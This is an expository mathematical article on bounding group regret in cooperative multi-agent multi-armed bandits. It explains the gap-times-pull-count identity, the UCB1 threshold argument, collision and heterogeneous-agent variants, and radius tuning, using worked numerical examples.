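# Bounding group regret in multi-agent bandits by counting suboptimal pulls under upper-confidence rules

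## Several agents choosing among the same options

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a decision-maker, or agent, picks one option from a fixed set in each round and receives a random reward. Each option has its own average reward. The agent does not know these averages and wants to collect as much reward as possible over many rounds. Most papers call an option an "arm", after an imaginary slot machine with several arms. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, explain that an ordinary slot machine has one arm and is likened to a bandit because it takes players' money. They then describe an application they consider worthier, in which the options are treatments of unknown efficacy for a long sequence of patients.

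Choosing well is difficult because each pick has to serve two purposes. Exploitation means picking the option with the best record so far to gain reward now. Exploration means picking an option with a short record to learn more about it, usually by giving up some immediate reward. Suppose two options give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise. An agent tries each once. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the better option gives 0 and the worse one gives 1. If the agent then always picks the option with the higher average, it never returns to the better one, whose average stays at 0 while the other's stays above 0. Over 100,000 rounds, such an agent loses about 20,000 in expected reward, so this case adds about 3,000 to the expected loss. An agent that alternates between the two options loses 10,000 in expectation.

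This kind of loss, measured against always picking the best option, is called regret. Under both naive rules, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Better rules keep trying every option, but less and less often, and their regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

### The model with M agents

Suppose M agents choose among the same K options for T rounds, so that what one agent learns about an option is useful to the others. *Collaborative Learning of Stochastic Bandits over a Social Network* (Kolla, Jagannathan and Gopalan, 2016) gives two examples: servers in a large recommendation system, which lack the bandwidth to pool everything they observe, and drivers who compare routes through a navigation app. If ten agents share every reward, each sees ten rewards per round instead of one. The group may then need only about as many pulls in total to identify a poor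 option as a single agent would need alone, rather than ten times as many. How much of this saving a group achieves depends on which agents' rewards each agent can see.

The analysis assumes that each option's reward distribution is the same in every round and for every agent, so an agent learns as much from a neighbour's reward as from its own. It also assumes that every agent can pick every option. *Cooperative Bandit Learning in Directed Networks with Arm-Access Constraints* (Makridis and Charalambous, 2026) drops this last assumption and lets each agent reach only some of the options. It compares each agent with the best option within its reach, because an agent that cannot reach the best option overall loses a fixed amount in every round however well it learns.

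All agents choose at the same moment. When agent a chooses for round t + 1, it knows the rewards that reached it up to round t, but not what the others are about to do. So agents with the same information and the same rule will make the same mistake together.

Here, two agents that pick the same option in the same round receive separate, independent rewards. *Distributed Cooperative Decision Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits* (Landgren, Srivastava and Leonard, 2020) analyses both this "unconstrained" model and a "constrained" one, in which an agent receives a reward only if no other agent picked the same option in that round. The standard example of the constrained model is radio transmitters that block each other on a shared channel. The group does best in the constrained model when its members spread out over the M best options, and in the unconstrained model when they all settle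 on the single best one, so a regret bound for one model does not carry over to the other.

Independence between agents' rewards also matters a good deal in the proofs. Madhushani and Leonard (2019), in *Heterogeneous Stochastic Interactions for Multiple Agents in a Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, study agents who observe their neighbours only some of the time, and in their model all agents that pick the same option in a given round receive the same reward. If ten agents pick one option, the average of their rewards therefore has the full variance of a single reward, rather than the tenth of it that ten independent rewards would give. Madhushani and Leonard allow for this by multiplying the variance parameter by the number of agents. The leading constant of their bound grows by the same factor, so it is roughly ten times as large for ten agents.

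Other kinds of independence matter less. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) notes that its single-agent bounds still hold when the rewards of different options depend on each other. The rewards of one option can also depend on each other over time, provided each new reward has mean μ_i given that option's earlier rewards. A second copy of the same draw fails this condition because the first copy already determines its value.

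Finally, the agents know how noisy the rewards are. The usual way to state this is that rewards are sub-Gaussian with a known parameter σ, which means that

ln E[exp(β(X − μ))] ≤ σ²β²/2 for every real number β,

where X is the reward and μ its mean. A normal distribution with variance σ² satisfies this with equality, and in words the condition is that the tails of the reward are no heavier than those of that normal distribution. Madhushani and Leonard suggest the noise level of a sensor as an example of a σ that agents might plausibly know. Rewards between 0 and 1 always satisfy the condition with σ = 1/2, so agents who know only that their rewards lie in this range already have a valid σ.

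### Gaps, pulls and observations

Option i has mean reward μ_i, and the highest of these means is μ_max. The gap of option i is Δ_i = μ_max − μ_i, the expected reward an agent gives up each time it picks option i instead of the best one. An option with a positive gap is suboptimal.

With several agents, pulls and observations need separate symbols. The pull count n_i^a(T) is the number of times agent a itself has chosen option i by round T. The observation count N_i^a(t) is the number of rewards from option i that agent a has seen by round t, including those shared with it. An agent's regret depends on its pull counts, while the accuracy of its estimates depends on its observation counts. For example, an agent that never pulls a suboptimal option but sees the rewards of nine others that do has a pull count of zero and incurs no regret from that option, yet may still know its mean quite accurately.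 The two counts are equal for a lone agent, so single-agent papers use one symbol for both. Readers who treat them as the same in the group setting will misread the bounds.

Group cumulative regret is the expected reward that all the agents together lose over T rounds:

R(T) = M · T · μ_max − (expected total reward of all M agents).

It equals the sum, over options and agents, of the gap times the expected pull count, an identity on which the whole method depends.

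In a communication graph, each agent is a node, and a link between two agents means that each sees the other's choice and reward after every round (in some algorithms, linked agents send each other running estimates instead). When agents see raw rewards, N_i^a(t) is the number of times agent a and its neighbours have pulled option i. Under full sharing, every pair is linked, so all agents have the same observation count for each option, equal to the whole group's pulls of it. With no links, N_i^a(t) = n_i^a(t), and the group is M separate learners. Kolla and colleagues also study a circle and a star. With ten agents, each agent on the circle sees three rewards per round, including its own. In the star, the hub sees all ten and each outer agent sees two, its own and the hub's.

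The running example from here on is one of their simulations, with 10 agents, two options that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.5, and T = 100,000 rounds, so ln T = 11.513. The gap of the worse option is 0.2. A group that always picked the better option would collect 700,000 on average. A group that picked at random would collect 600,000, for a regret of 100,000, and a useful bound should be far below that.

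### The UCB1 rule

An upper-confidence rule deals with exploration by being optimistic about whatever it knows little of. UCB1, the version that Auer and colleagues analysed, works for rewards between 0 and 1. The agent first picks each option once. After t rounds, it picks for round t + 1 the option with the largest value of

(average of the rewards seen from option i) + √(2 ln t / N_i(t)).

The second term is the confidence radius. It shrinks as observations of option i accumulate and creeps up with time when they do not. An option can therefore come out on top for either of two reasons: it has paid well, or nobody has looked at it for a while. For sub-Gaussian rewards the matching radius is σ√(8 ln t / N_i(t)), which reduces to the expression above when σ = 1/2. (Papers differ on whether t counts the rounds already finished or includes the one about to start. The difference has no effect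 on the part of a bound that grows with T.)

Suppose a single agent has the unlucky start described earlier. Option 1, the better one, gives a reward of 0 in round 1, and option 2 gives a reward of 1 in round 2. The next three rounds might go as follows.

| Round | Option 1: average + radius | Option 2: average + radius | Pick | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 + 1.177 = 1.177 | 1 + 1.177 = 2.177 | option 2 | 0 |
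| 4 | 0 + 1.482 = 1.482 | 0.5 + 1.048 = 1.548 | option 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 + 1.665 = 1.665 | 0.333 + 0.961 = 1.295 | option 1 | 1 |

In round 3 both options have one observation and the same radius, √(2 ln 2 / 1) = 1.177, so the agent chooses the one with the higher average. By round 4 option 2 has two observations and a radius of √(2 ln 3 / 2) = 1.048, but its upper confidence bound is still slightly higher. In round 5 the agent returns to option 1, although that option's only reward so far was 0, because its radius has grown from 1.177 to 1.665 without any new observations. A rule that always chose the higher average would have stayed with option 2 for the remaining 99,995 rounds.

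In a group, each agent runs the same rule, using its observation count N_i^a(t) and the average of all the rewards it has seen. Under full sharing in the running example, each agent has seen ten rewards from each option after two rounds. The radius going into round 3 is therefore √(2 ln 2 / 10) = 0.372, compared with 1.177 for a lone agent, so the estimates become precise much sooner. But UCB1 involves no randomness, so ten agents with identical records make identical choices if they break ties the same way. When they all pick the worse option, the group loses 2.0 in expected reward that round, while a lone agent would lose 0.2.

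### Where the analysis comes from

In 1985 Lai and Robbins introduced rules based on upper confidence bounds and proved that the regret of any reasonable rule must grow at least logarithmically. Their guarantees were asymptotic, and their index was generally hard to compute. Anantharam, Varaiya and Walrand (1987), in *Asymptotically efficient allocation rules for the multiarmed bandit problem with multiple plays*, extended the theory to a controller that samples a fixed number of options at each step, which is still the benchmark for a group with a central coordinator. Rajeev Agrawal simplified the index in 1995, and in 2002 Auer and colleagues gave a proof of about a page that bounds the regret of UCB1 after any number of rounds. Nearly every later argument in this area adapts that proof. In an early networked version, *Bandit Problems in Networks* by Kar, Poor and Cui, one agent sees rewards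 and the others see only its choices. Properly cooperative versions date from about 2015. Landgren, Srivastava and Leonard (2015), in *On Distributed Cooperative Decision-Making in Multiarmed Bandits*, had agents average their estimates with those of their neighbours. A few months later, Kolla and colleagues had agents pass on their raw choices and rewards.

### The order of the proof

The proofs for these cooperative rules follow the same sequence, whatever the graph.

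1. Rewrite group regret as gaps times expected pull counts. After this step only the pulls of suboptimal options need a bound.
2. For each suboptimal option i, choose a threshold ℓ_i: a number of observations large enough that the confidence radius is at most half the gap. An agent that has seen that many rewards from option i picks it again only if some estimate is badly wrong.
3. Count the pulls that agents can make before they reach the threshold. The communication graph enters here. Without sharing, each of the M agents may need ℓ_i pulls of its own; under full sharing the whole group needs about ℓ_i between them. Since ℓ_i is proportional to ln T, these pulls produce the leading term of the bound, the part that grows with ln T.
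4. Bound the expected number of pulls beyond the threshold with a concentration inequality, a theorem that limits the chance that an average lies far from its mean. For UCB1 that chance falls so fast with t that its sum over all rounds stays finite. The result is an additive term, which does not grow with T but may grow with M and K.
5. Add the two parts over all agents, multiply by the gap Δ_i, and sum over the suboptimal options.

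## Writing group regret as a count of suboptimal pulls

Group regret is a statement about rewards, which are noisy, while an upper-confidence rule only determines which option an agent picks. The identity that links the two is

R(T) = Σ_a Σ_i Δ_i · E[n_i^a(T)],

where the sums run over all M agents and all suboptimal options. Lai and Robbins already used the single-agent version in 1985, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still derives its regret bound for UCB from it.

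### The proof, line by line

Write c^a(t) for the option that agent a picks in round t and X^a(t) for the reward it receives. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so group regret splits into one piece per agent and round:

R(T) = Σ_a Σ_t E[μ_max − X^a(t)].

Now condition on the past. Hold fixed everything that happened before round t, together with the choice c^a(t). The agent chose without seeing X^a(t), so this reward is a fresh draw from the chosen option:

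E[X^a(t) | past, c^a(t)] = μ_{c^a(t)}.

Averaging both sides over all possible pasts gives E[X^a(t)] = E[μ_{c^a(t)}]. Each reward can therefore give way to the mean of the option that produced it, and μ_max minus that mean is a gap:

R(T) = Σ_a Σ_t E[Δ_{c^a(t)}].

The conditioning matters because choices depend on earlier rewards. An agent tends to drop an option after a run of unusually low rewards, so its recorded average for that option is too low in expectation. The proof avoids this bias by working with one new reward at a time rather than with recorded averages.

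It remains to group the rounds by option. An agent picks exactly one option per round, so

Δ_{c^a(t)} = Σ_i Δ_i · 1[c^a(t) = i],

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Over T rounds, the brackets for option i add up to n_i^a(T). Taking expectations gives the identity, and the best option drops out because its gap is zero.

The regrouping involves no probability, and the only fact it uses about the counts is that they add up to the number of rounds. LeanBandits' *Stochastic multi-armed bandits*, a plan for formalising bandit theory in the proof language Lean, defines regret in terms of the means, so the identity takes four lines of algebra and holds in every run. The computer-checked proof in Faber (2026), *Verification of Discrete Upper Confidence Bound algorithm in Isabelle/HOL*, also works run by run before taking expectations.

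The proof does not use the agents' rule or the communication graph. It also holds when the agents' rewards are dependent on each other, so it covers Madhushani and Leonard's model of identical rewards.

### Why only the total count matters to the group

Since Δ_i is the same for every agent, the sum over agents can move inside:

R(T) = Σ_i Δ_i · E[Σ_a n_i^a(T)].

In the running example, the worse option has a gap of 0.2, so 1,000 pulls of it add 200 to the group's regret. Counting rewards gives the same answer, since 999,000 pulls at 0.7 and 1,000 pulls at 0.5 yield 699,800 on average, against 700,000 if every pull were of the better option. The group's regret is the same whether one agent made all 1,000 suboptimal pulls or each of the ten made 100.

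To prove that group regret stays below 1,000, it is enough to show that the ten agents together pick the worse option fewer than 5,000 times, on average, in their million choices. This is a much easier thing to work on than a sum of rewards. For upper-confidence rules, the threshold argument bounds that count. (With more than two options the gaps act as weights. A thousand pulls at a gap of 0.2 cost as much as ten thousand at a gap of 0.02, so a regret figure alone does not reveal the counts behind it.)

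How suboptimal pulls are split among agents strongly affects individual regret. Landgren and colleagues simulated groups of five on several graphs and found that the central agent of a star had lower regret than the best agent in a fully connected group, although the star did poorly as a group. The four outer agents did most of the exploring. Which agent makes a pull also determines who learns from it, which affects how many suboptimal pulls come later, but the pull itself adds the same regret to the group's total whichever agent makes it.

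### Expected regret, realised regret and bounds that hold with high probability

Papers use "regret" for at least three quantities. Realised regret is M · T · μ_max minus the rewards the agents received in one run. Pseudo-regret replaces those rewards with the means of the chosen options, so in one run it equals Σ_a Σ_i Δ_i n_i^a(T), without an expectation. Expected regret is the average of either one over all runs, and the two averages agree because the reward noise has mean zero. Kolla and colleagues define the regret of the network as a pseudo-regret and then bound its expectation. Landgren and colleagues equate a sum of the chosen options' means with a sum of expected counts, which is correct only if the first sum is also taken in expectation.

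Realised regret can vary widely between runs even when the group makes the same choices. A reward that is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise has variance 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the sum of a million independent rewards of this kind has variance 210,000 and a standard deviation of about 458. A group that always picks the better option has zero pseudo-regret, but its realised regret is typically a few hundred above or below zero. If the group instead makes 1,000 pulls of the worse option on a schedule fixed in advance, its expected regret is 200, but its realised regret is negative in about one run out of three. Estimating this expected regret by averaging realised regret would take more than 50,000 runs to get the standard error down to 2. Counting the pulls of the worse option and multiplying by 0.2 gives the expected regret from a single run. Under a learning rule the counts also vary,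 but using them still removes the noise in the rewards.

Expected regret can also average over very different runs. For the single agent that always pulls the arm with the higher average, the unlucky start adds 3,000 to expected regret, but a run that begins this way loses about 20,000.

A high-probability bound guarantees that pseudo-regret is at most x with probability at least 1 − δ. It can be converted to a bound on expected regret, and vice versa, but the conversion can give a looser bound.

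- From expectation to high probability, the general tool is Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative exceeds 20 times its mean at most 5% of the time. An expected regret of 200 therefore guarantees only that pseudo-regret stays below 4,000 in 95% of runs. The inequality does not apply to realised regret, which can be negative.
- From high probability to expectation, add δ times the worst possible loss. In the running example that loss is 200,000, so a bound with δ = 0.05 picks up an extra 10,000 and becomes nearly useless. With δ equal to one in a million the extra is 0.2.

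*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* bounds only expected regret, for brevity. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) bounds the probability that regret exceeds a given level and examines how much a thinner tail increases expected regret.

Pull counts may differ greatly between runs even when expected regret is low. Wang, Ye and Zhong (2026), in *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits*, define a rule's instability as the largest standard deviation of a final pull count. For a single agent, under a condition on the rule's regret, they prove that worst-case regret times instability is at least a constant times T^(3/2). A rule whose worst-case regret grows only like √T must therefore have instability that grows in proportion to T. The proofs below bound expected counts, so they do not guarantee a small count in every run.

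### When agents that collide earn nothing

The identity relies on a benchmark of M · μ_max per round, which the group cannot reach in Landgren and colleagues' constrained model because agents that choose the same option receive no reward. Over T rounds, the benchmark in that model is T times the sum of the M highest means, with one agent on each of the M best options. This assumes at least as many options as agents.

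The running example, with ten agents and two options, violates that assumption. For this case, *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (2018) defines the benchmark as K − 1 agents on the K − 1 best options and the rest on the worst one. One agent would then earn 0.7 per round and the other nine nothing, for a total of 70,000 instead of 700,000.

A smaller case shows what happens to the counts. Take two agents, three options with means 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, and 1,000 rounds. The benchmark is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 per round. Suppose agent A always picks option 1, and agent B sometimes strays from option 2:

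| A and B pick | Rounds | Expected group reward per round | Loss per round | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| options 1 and 2 | 800 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| option 1, both | 100 | 0 | 1.2 | 120 |
| options 1 and 3 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 30 |

Regret is 150. The identity from the independent-reward model would give 0.2 × 800 + 0.5 × 100 = 210. That total includes 160 for B's pulls of option 2, even though B should be pulling that option, and nothing for the collisions, because they happen on the option with zero gap.

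Besson and Kaufmann (2017), in *Multi-Player Bandits Revisited*, prove the identity that replaces it. Let μ_(M) be the M-th highest mean, n_i(T) the total pulls of option i by all agents, and C_i(T) the number of agents that have collided on option i, where two agents colliding once count as two. Then regret is the sum of three terms:

- pulls of options outside the M best: Σ (μ_(M) − μ_i) · E[n_i(T)];
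- neglect of the M best options: Σ (μ_i − μ_(M)) · (T − E[n_i(T)]);
- collisions on any option: Σ μ_i · E[C_i(T)].

In the example, the pulls of option 3 contribute 0.3 × 100 = 30. The neglect term is 0.2 × (1,000 − 1,100) = −20, which is negative because the agents pulled option 1 more often than there were rounds. Collisions add 0.7 × 200 = 140, and the total is again 150.

Besson and Kaufmann also show that regret is at least the term for pulls of bad options, which is 30 here. Counting bad pulls therefore still gives a lower bound, but an upper bound requires a separate limit on collisions among the good options.

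Landgren and colleagues handle this by ranking the agents in advance, so that agent k aims for the k-th best option. They call a pull incorrect if the option is outside the M best or belongs to another agent. They count each incorrect pull as losing the full mean of the option the agent should have picked, plus the full mean of the other agent's option if it took one. In the example, B's 200 incorrect pulls add 200 × 0.5 = 100, and the 100 of them that landed on A's option add another 100 × 0.7 = 70. The total of 170 is above the true 150 because it leaves out the rewards B earned from option 3.

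### When agents have different best options

The identity survives if the same option pays different agents differently, but the gap then needs an agent index. With μ_i^a as the mean reward of option i for agent a, and Δ_i^a as its shortfall from that agent's own best option,

R(T) = Σ_a Σ_i Δ_i^a · E[n_i^a(T)].

Chawla, Vial and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Heterogeneous Multi-Armed Bandits*, study a group in which each agent faces one of several bandit problems with the same options. In their example, users of a review site choose among pizzerias. One user wants the best deep-dish pizza and another wants the best Neapolitan, but a positive review may not mention the style. Each user's regret depends on the style that user wants.

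The total count per option no longer determines group regret. Suppose five of the ten agents in the running example have the two means swapped. Then 1,000 pulls of option 2 add 200 to group regret if they come from the five unchanged agents, and nothing if they come from the other five. Totals still determine regret within each set of agents that face the same problem, so a proof can count pulls separately for each set. The same indexed gap covers Makridis and Charalambous's model of limited access to options.

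*Distributed Multi-Agent Bandits Over Erdős-Rényi Random Networks* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also lets an option's mean reward differ between agents, but its gaps carry no agent index. It computes them from each option's mean across all agents, so everyone shares one best option and the original identity holds with these averaged gaps. Suppose option 1 has mean reward 0.9 for agent A and 0.5 for agent B, while option 2 has 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The averages are 0.7 and 0.5, so option 1 is best for everyone. Each time B picks option 2, regret rises by 0.2, although B's own mean reward is 0.3 higher than it would be from option 1. This definition makes sense if an agent's reward is only a local reading of some common quantity, but not if the group wants to collect the rewards themselves. B also can never find the shared best option from its own rewards, so without communication its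 regret can grow in proportion to T.

### When agents act at different rates

In *Cooperative Stochastic Bandits with Asynchronous Agents and Constrained Feedback*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let agent a act only once every ω_a rounds, so it makes T_a = ⌊T/ω_a⌋ choices (rounded down). The benchmark becomes μ_max · Σ_a T_a, and the proof still holds when each agent's sum runs over its own decision rounds. If five agents in the running example act every round and five act every tenth round, the group makes 550,000 choices and the benchmark is 385,000. A thousand pulls of the worse option still add 200 to the regret. Keeping the old benchmark of 700,000 would add 315,000 of spurious regret for rounds in which agents did nothing.

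The counts are harder to bound when agents act at different rates. In Yang and colleagues' model, an agent collects a reward from any option it pulls but sees that reward only if the option is on its local list. If a poor option is on the list of only one slow agent, observations of it arrive slowly, its confidence radius stays wide, and under a shared upper-confidence rule all the other agents keep choosing it. Each of their pulls adds the full gap to group regret without adding an observation that could stop the next one.

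## Setting a threshold on the number of pulls

The threshold argument is easiest to follow for a single agent that uses UCB1, whose observation count N_i(t) equals its pull count n_i(t).

After t rounds, let m_i(t) be the average reward the agent has seen from option i, and let C_i(t) = √(2 ln t / N_i(t)) be the confidence radius. Write m_*(t) and C_*(t) for the same two quantities of the best option. The proof by Auer and colleagues rests on three events:

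- Underestimate: the best option's average is too low by at least its radius, m_*(t) ≤ μ_max − C_*(t).
- Overestimate: option i's average is too high by at least its radius, m_i(t) ≥ μ_i + C_i(t).
- Wide radius: the gap is smaller than twice option i's radius, Δ_i < 2C_i(t).

### Why a suboptimal pull needs one of these events

If the agent picks option i for round t + 1, at least one of the three events holds after round t. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, prove this by contradiction. Suppose that all three are false. Then

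m_*(t) + C_*(t) > μ_max = μ_i + Δ_i ≥ μ_i + 2C_i(t) > m_i(t) + C_i(t).

The first step holds because the best option is not underestimated, the equality is the definition of the gap, the next step holds because the radius is not wide, and the last holds because option i is not overestimated. The best option's upper confidence bound is therefore strictly higher than option i's, so the agent does not pick option i, however it breaks ties.

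The wide-radius event has a factor of 2 because option i's average may lie up to one radius above its true mean without counting as an overestimate, and the rule then adds another radius. The best option's radius does not appear in that event. If the agent has seen few rewards from the best option, this radius is large, which only raises the option's upper bound. The proof therefore needs no minimum number of observations of the best option, which is convenient because nothing has yet been shown about how often the agent picks it.

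### From the gap to a number of observations

The agent can do nothing about bad luck in its estimates, but the wide-radius event depends only on t and N_i(t). Squaring Δ_i ≥ 2√(2 ln t / N_i(t)) and rearranging shows that the event is false exactly when

N_i(t) ≥ 8 ln t / Δ_i².

The right-hand side creeps up over time. With the running example's gap of 0.2, it is 1,843 after 10,000 rounds and 2,303 after 100,000, rounding up, and each tenfold increase in t adds about 461. Since ln t never exceeds ln T, a single number covers the whole run:

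ℓ_i = 8 ln T / Δ_i², rounded up to a whole number.

In the running example, this threshold is 8 × 11.513 / 0.04, or 2,303 of the 100,000 rounds. If the worse option has been pulled that many times, its radius is √(2 × 11.513 / 2,303) = 0.1, half the gap, even at the end of the run.

Beyond the threshold, the agent can choose option i again only if an estimate is bad. In the example, overestimating option i at the end of the run would require 2,303 rewards with a true mean of 0.5 to average at least 0.6, more than nine standard deviations above that mean. Underestimating the better option would require a similarly unlikely average.

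### Splitting the count

Every pull of option i happens either before or after the agent has seen ℓ_i rewards from it. Each pull adds one to N_i, so there can be at most ℓ_i pulls of the first kind. This gives

n_i(T) ≤ ℓ_i + (number of pulls of option i made when N_i is already at least ℓ_i).

So far this is plain counting, and it is true of any whole number ℓ_i and any rule. The choice of ℓ_i matters for the second part. With the threshold above, every pull in that part needs an underestimate or an overestimate, so taking expectations gives

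E[n_i(T)] ≤ ℓ_i + Σ_t P(underestimate or overestimate after round t).

The sum stays bounded as T grows, so the leading term comes entirely from ℓ_i. Multiplying that term by the gap Δ_i gives a regret of 8 ln T / Δ_i, or about 461 in the running example.

The factor Δ_i² in the threshold becomes Δ_i in the regret, because a nearly optimal option is pulled more often but each pull adds less regret. Halving the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 quadruples the threshold to 9,211 and doubles the regret term to 921.

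### How far the threshold overshoots

The threshold is an upper limit, and UCB1 usually pulls the worse option far fewer times. Suppose that after 100,000 rounds both estimates are exactly right and the agent has 600 rewards from the worse option. That option's upper bound is 0.5 + 0.196 = 0.696, while the better option's is about 0.715, so the agent picks the better option. The wide-radius event still holds, since twice 0.196 is well above the gap of 0.2. When the estimates are good, this event is necessary for a pull of the worse option but far from sufficient.

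Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, work out how many pulls UCB1 makes when rewards are normally distributed and the radius is √(2 ln T / N) throughout. Their starting point is a version of the rule without noise. Such a rule keeps the upper bounds of all options nearly equal, because whichever option has the highest bound gets the next pull and its bound falls. For two options, this means solving

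μ_i + r/√n_i = μ_max + r/√n_*, with n_i + n_* = T and r = √(2 ln T).

They prove that the actual counts stay close to this solution. In the running example, r is 4.80 and the solution is about 497 pulls of the worse option, so the threshold is 4.6 times that number.

Most of that factor comes from requiring the radius to shrink to half the gap. Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui (2011), in *Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies*, consider two options whose rewards never vary. The averages are then always exact, so the agent does not pull the worse option when its radius is smaller than the whole gap. UCB1 therefore pulls that option at most 2 ln T / Δ_i² + 1 times, which is 577 in the example and, apart from the extra pull, a quarter of the threshold. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, Garivier and Cappé showed in 2011 that a more careful choice of events saves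 the same factor of four when rewards are noisy. Most papers on groups still use the simpler split because it is short and carries over easily.

The overshoot also explains why the proof must count pulls rather than rounds. In a typical run of the example, N_i never gets near 2,303, so the wide-radius event holds in nearly all 100,000 rounds. Summing its probability over all rounds would give a bound of about 100,000. The limit of ℓ_i applies only to rounds in which the agent picks option i, since only those rounds raise its count.

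*A Dynamic Observation Strategy for Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Madhushani and Leonard, 2020) reverses an inequality in the step that bounds the early pulls, placing N_i above the threshold instead of below it. The 2019 paper by Madhushani and Leonard has the correct inequality. Both versions, however, count the rounds in which option i's upper bound is at least as high as the best option's. With three or more options, the agent may pick some other option in such a round, which does not increase its own pull count for option i. Requiring that the agent pick option i fixes the step and leaves the final threshold unchanged.

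The three events and the threshold stay the same for an agent in a group, with N_i^a(t) in place of N_i(t). Landgren and colleagues use the same three events for agents that average their estimates, with a radius adjusted for the graph.

### Choosing the radius

UCB1's radius is one member of a family. For sub-Gaussian rewards with parameter σ, Madhushani and Leonard use

C_i(t) = σ√(2(ξ + 1) ln t / N_i(t)),

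where the constant ξ sets how much the agent explores. The three-event proof goes through word for word, because it never uses the formula for the radius. Setting Δ_i ≥ 2C_i(t) and solving for N_i as before gives the general threshold

ℓ_i = 8(ξ + 1)σ² ln T / Δ_i².

Rewards between 0 and 1 have σ = 1/2, so the radius becomes √((ξ + 1) ln t / (2N_i)). This equals UCB1's radius, √(2 ln t / N_i), when ξ = 3, and the general threshold then reduces to UCB1's threshold, 8 ln T / Δ_i². The threshold is proportional to σ², so an agent that conservatively uses σ = 1 for such rewards quadruples its threshold, from 2,303 to 9,211 in the example.

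Other papers put a different letter in the same place. The table translates them for one agent and rewards between 0 and 1.

| Source | Radius | UCB1 is the case | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madhushani and Leonard | √((ξ + 1) ln t / (2N)) | ξ = 3 | 2(ξ + 1) ln T / Δ² |
| Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi | √(α ln t / (2N)) | α = 4 | 2α ln T / Δ² |
| Landgren and colleagues | √(γ ln t / (2N)) | γ = 4 | 2γ ln T / Δ² |
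| Salomon and colleagues | √(ρ ln t / N) | ρ = 2 | 4ρ ln T / Δ² |

A smaller ξ lowers the threshold, and with it the leading term. It also narrows the radius, so underestimates and overestimates become more frequent: with a fixed number of observations, the chance of each is at most t^−(ξ+1). The bound that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove for a single agent shows both effects. In the notation used here, for ξ > 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, each suboptimal option contributes at most

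2(ξ + 1) ln T / Δ_i + (ξ + 1)/(ξ − 1)

to the regret. For the running example this gives the following.

| ξ | Threshold (pulls) | Leading term | Additive term | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (UCB1) | 2,303 | 460.5 | 2 | 462.5 |
| 2 | 1,727 | 345.4 | 3 | 348.4 |
| 1.5 | 1,440 | 287.8 | 5 | 292.8 |
| 1.1 | 1,209 | 241.8 | 21 | 262.8 |
| 1.01 | 1,158 | 231.4 | 201 | 432.4 |

The bound reaches its minimum of 262 at about ξ = 1.13 and goes to infinity as ξ approaches 1. Quoting only the leading term would make ξ = 1.01 look like the best choice in the table.

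The blow-up at ξ = 1 comes from the proof technique. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that a finer way of adding up the failure probabilities, called peeling, gives logarithmic regret for any ξ > 0. The true limit is ξ = 0, or ρ = 1/2 in the notation of Salomon and colleagues, who prove that for smaller ρ, regret on some problems grows roughly like T^(1−2ρ), much faster than a logarithm.

Their example compares a fair coin, which gives a reward of 1 or 0, with an option whose reward is always slightly less than 0.5. Suppose the coin's early rewards are so poor that its upper bound falls below the constant option's reward. When the constant in the radius is small, the radius grows too slowly for the coin's bound to recover before the end of the run, so the agent never tries the coin again. Such a start is unlikely, and its probability shrinks as T grows. But the loss it causes is proportional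 to T, and when ρ is below 1/2 the probability shrinks too slowly to offset the growing loss.

The danger of setting ρ too low can be hard to see at realistic horizons. Salomon and Audibert (2011), in *Robustness of anytime bandit policies*, ran 100,000 simulations of each rule and found that values of ρ between 0.2 and 0.5 generally gave lower average regret than ρ = 0.5 for horizons up to 100 million rounds. Tuning ρ by simulation may therefore lead to a value for which no logarithmic bound holds. UCB1 uses ρ = 2, four times the critical value of 0.5.

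An agent that knows T in advance can use ln T instead of ln t in the radius, as the blog post *Bandit theory part I* (2016) does in its short version of the proof. The threshold is still 8 ln T / Δ_i², but the radius is wider in the early rounds, so the agent explores more then and is less likely to abandon the best option after a few bad rewards. Salomon and Audibert report that under UCB1 the upper bound on the probability of a pull count far above ln T / Δ_i² falls only like 1/(ln T)³. With ln T in the radius, it falls like a power of 1/T. They also prove that no rule can achieve the faster rate for all rewards between 0 and 1 without knowing T.

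### When the threshold exceeds the horizon

Now change the means to 0.7 and 0.68 and keep everything else. The gap is 0.02, ten times smaller, so the threshold is a hundred times larger:

8 × 11.513 / 0.0004 ≈ 230,259.

The agent makes only 100,000 choices, so it can never reach this threshold of 230,259 pulls. The bound n_i(T) ≤ 230,259 plus a few failures is true, but it is weaker than the trivial bound n_i(T) ≤ 100,000. The leading term of the regret bound is 4,605, but an agent that picked the worse option in every round would lose only 0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000.

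UCB1 itself still does reasonably well. The formula from Han and colleagues gives about 17,100 pulls of the worse option and a regret of about 342, compared with a regret of 1,000 for an agent that picks at random. The agent has trouble telling the options apart, so it spreads its pulls more evenly, but each mistake adds little regret.

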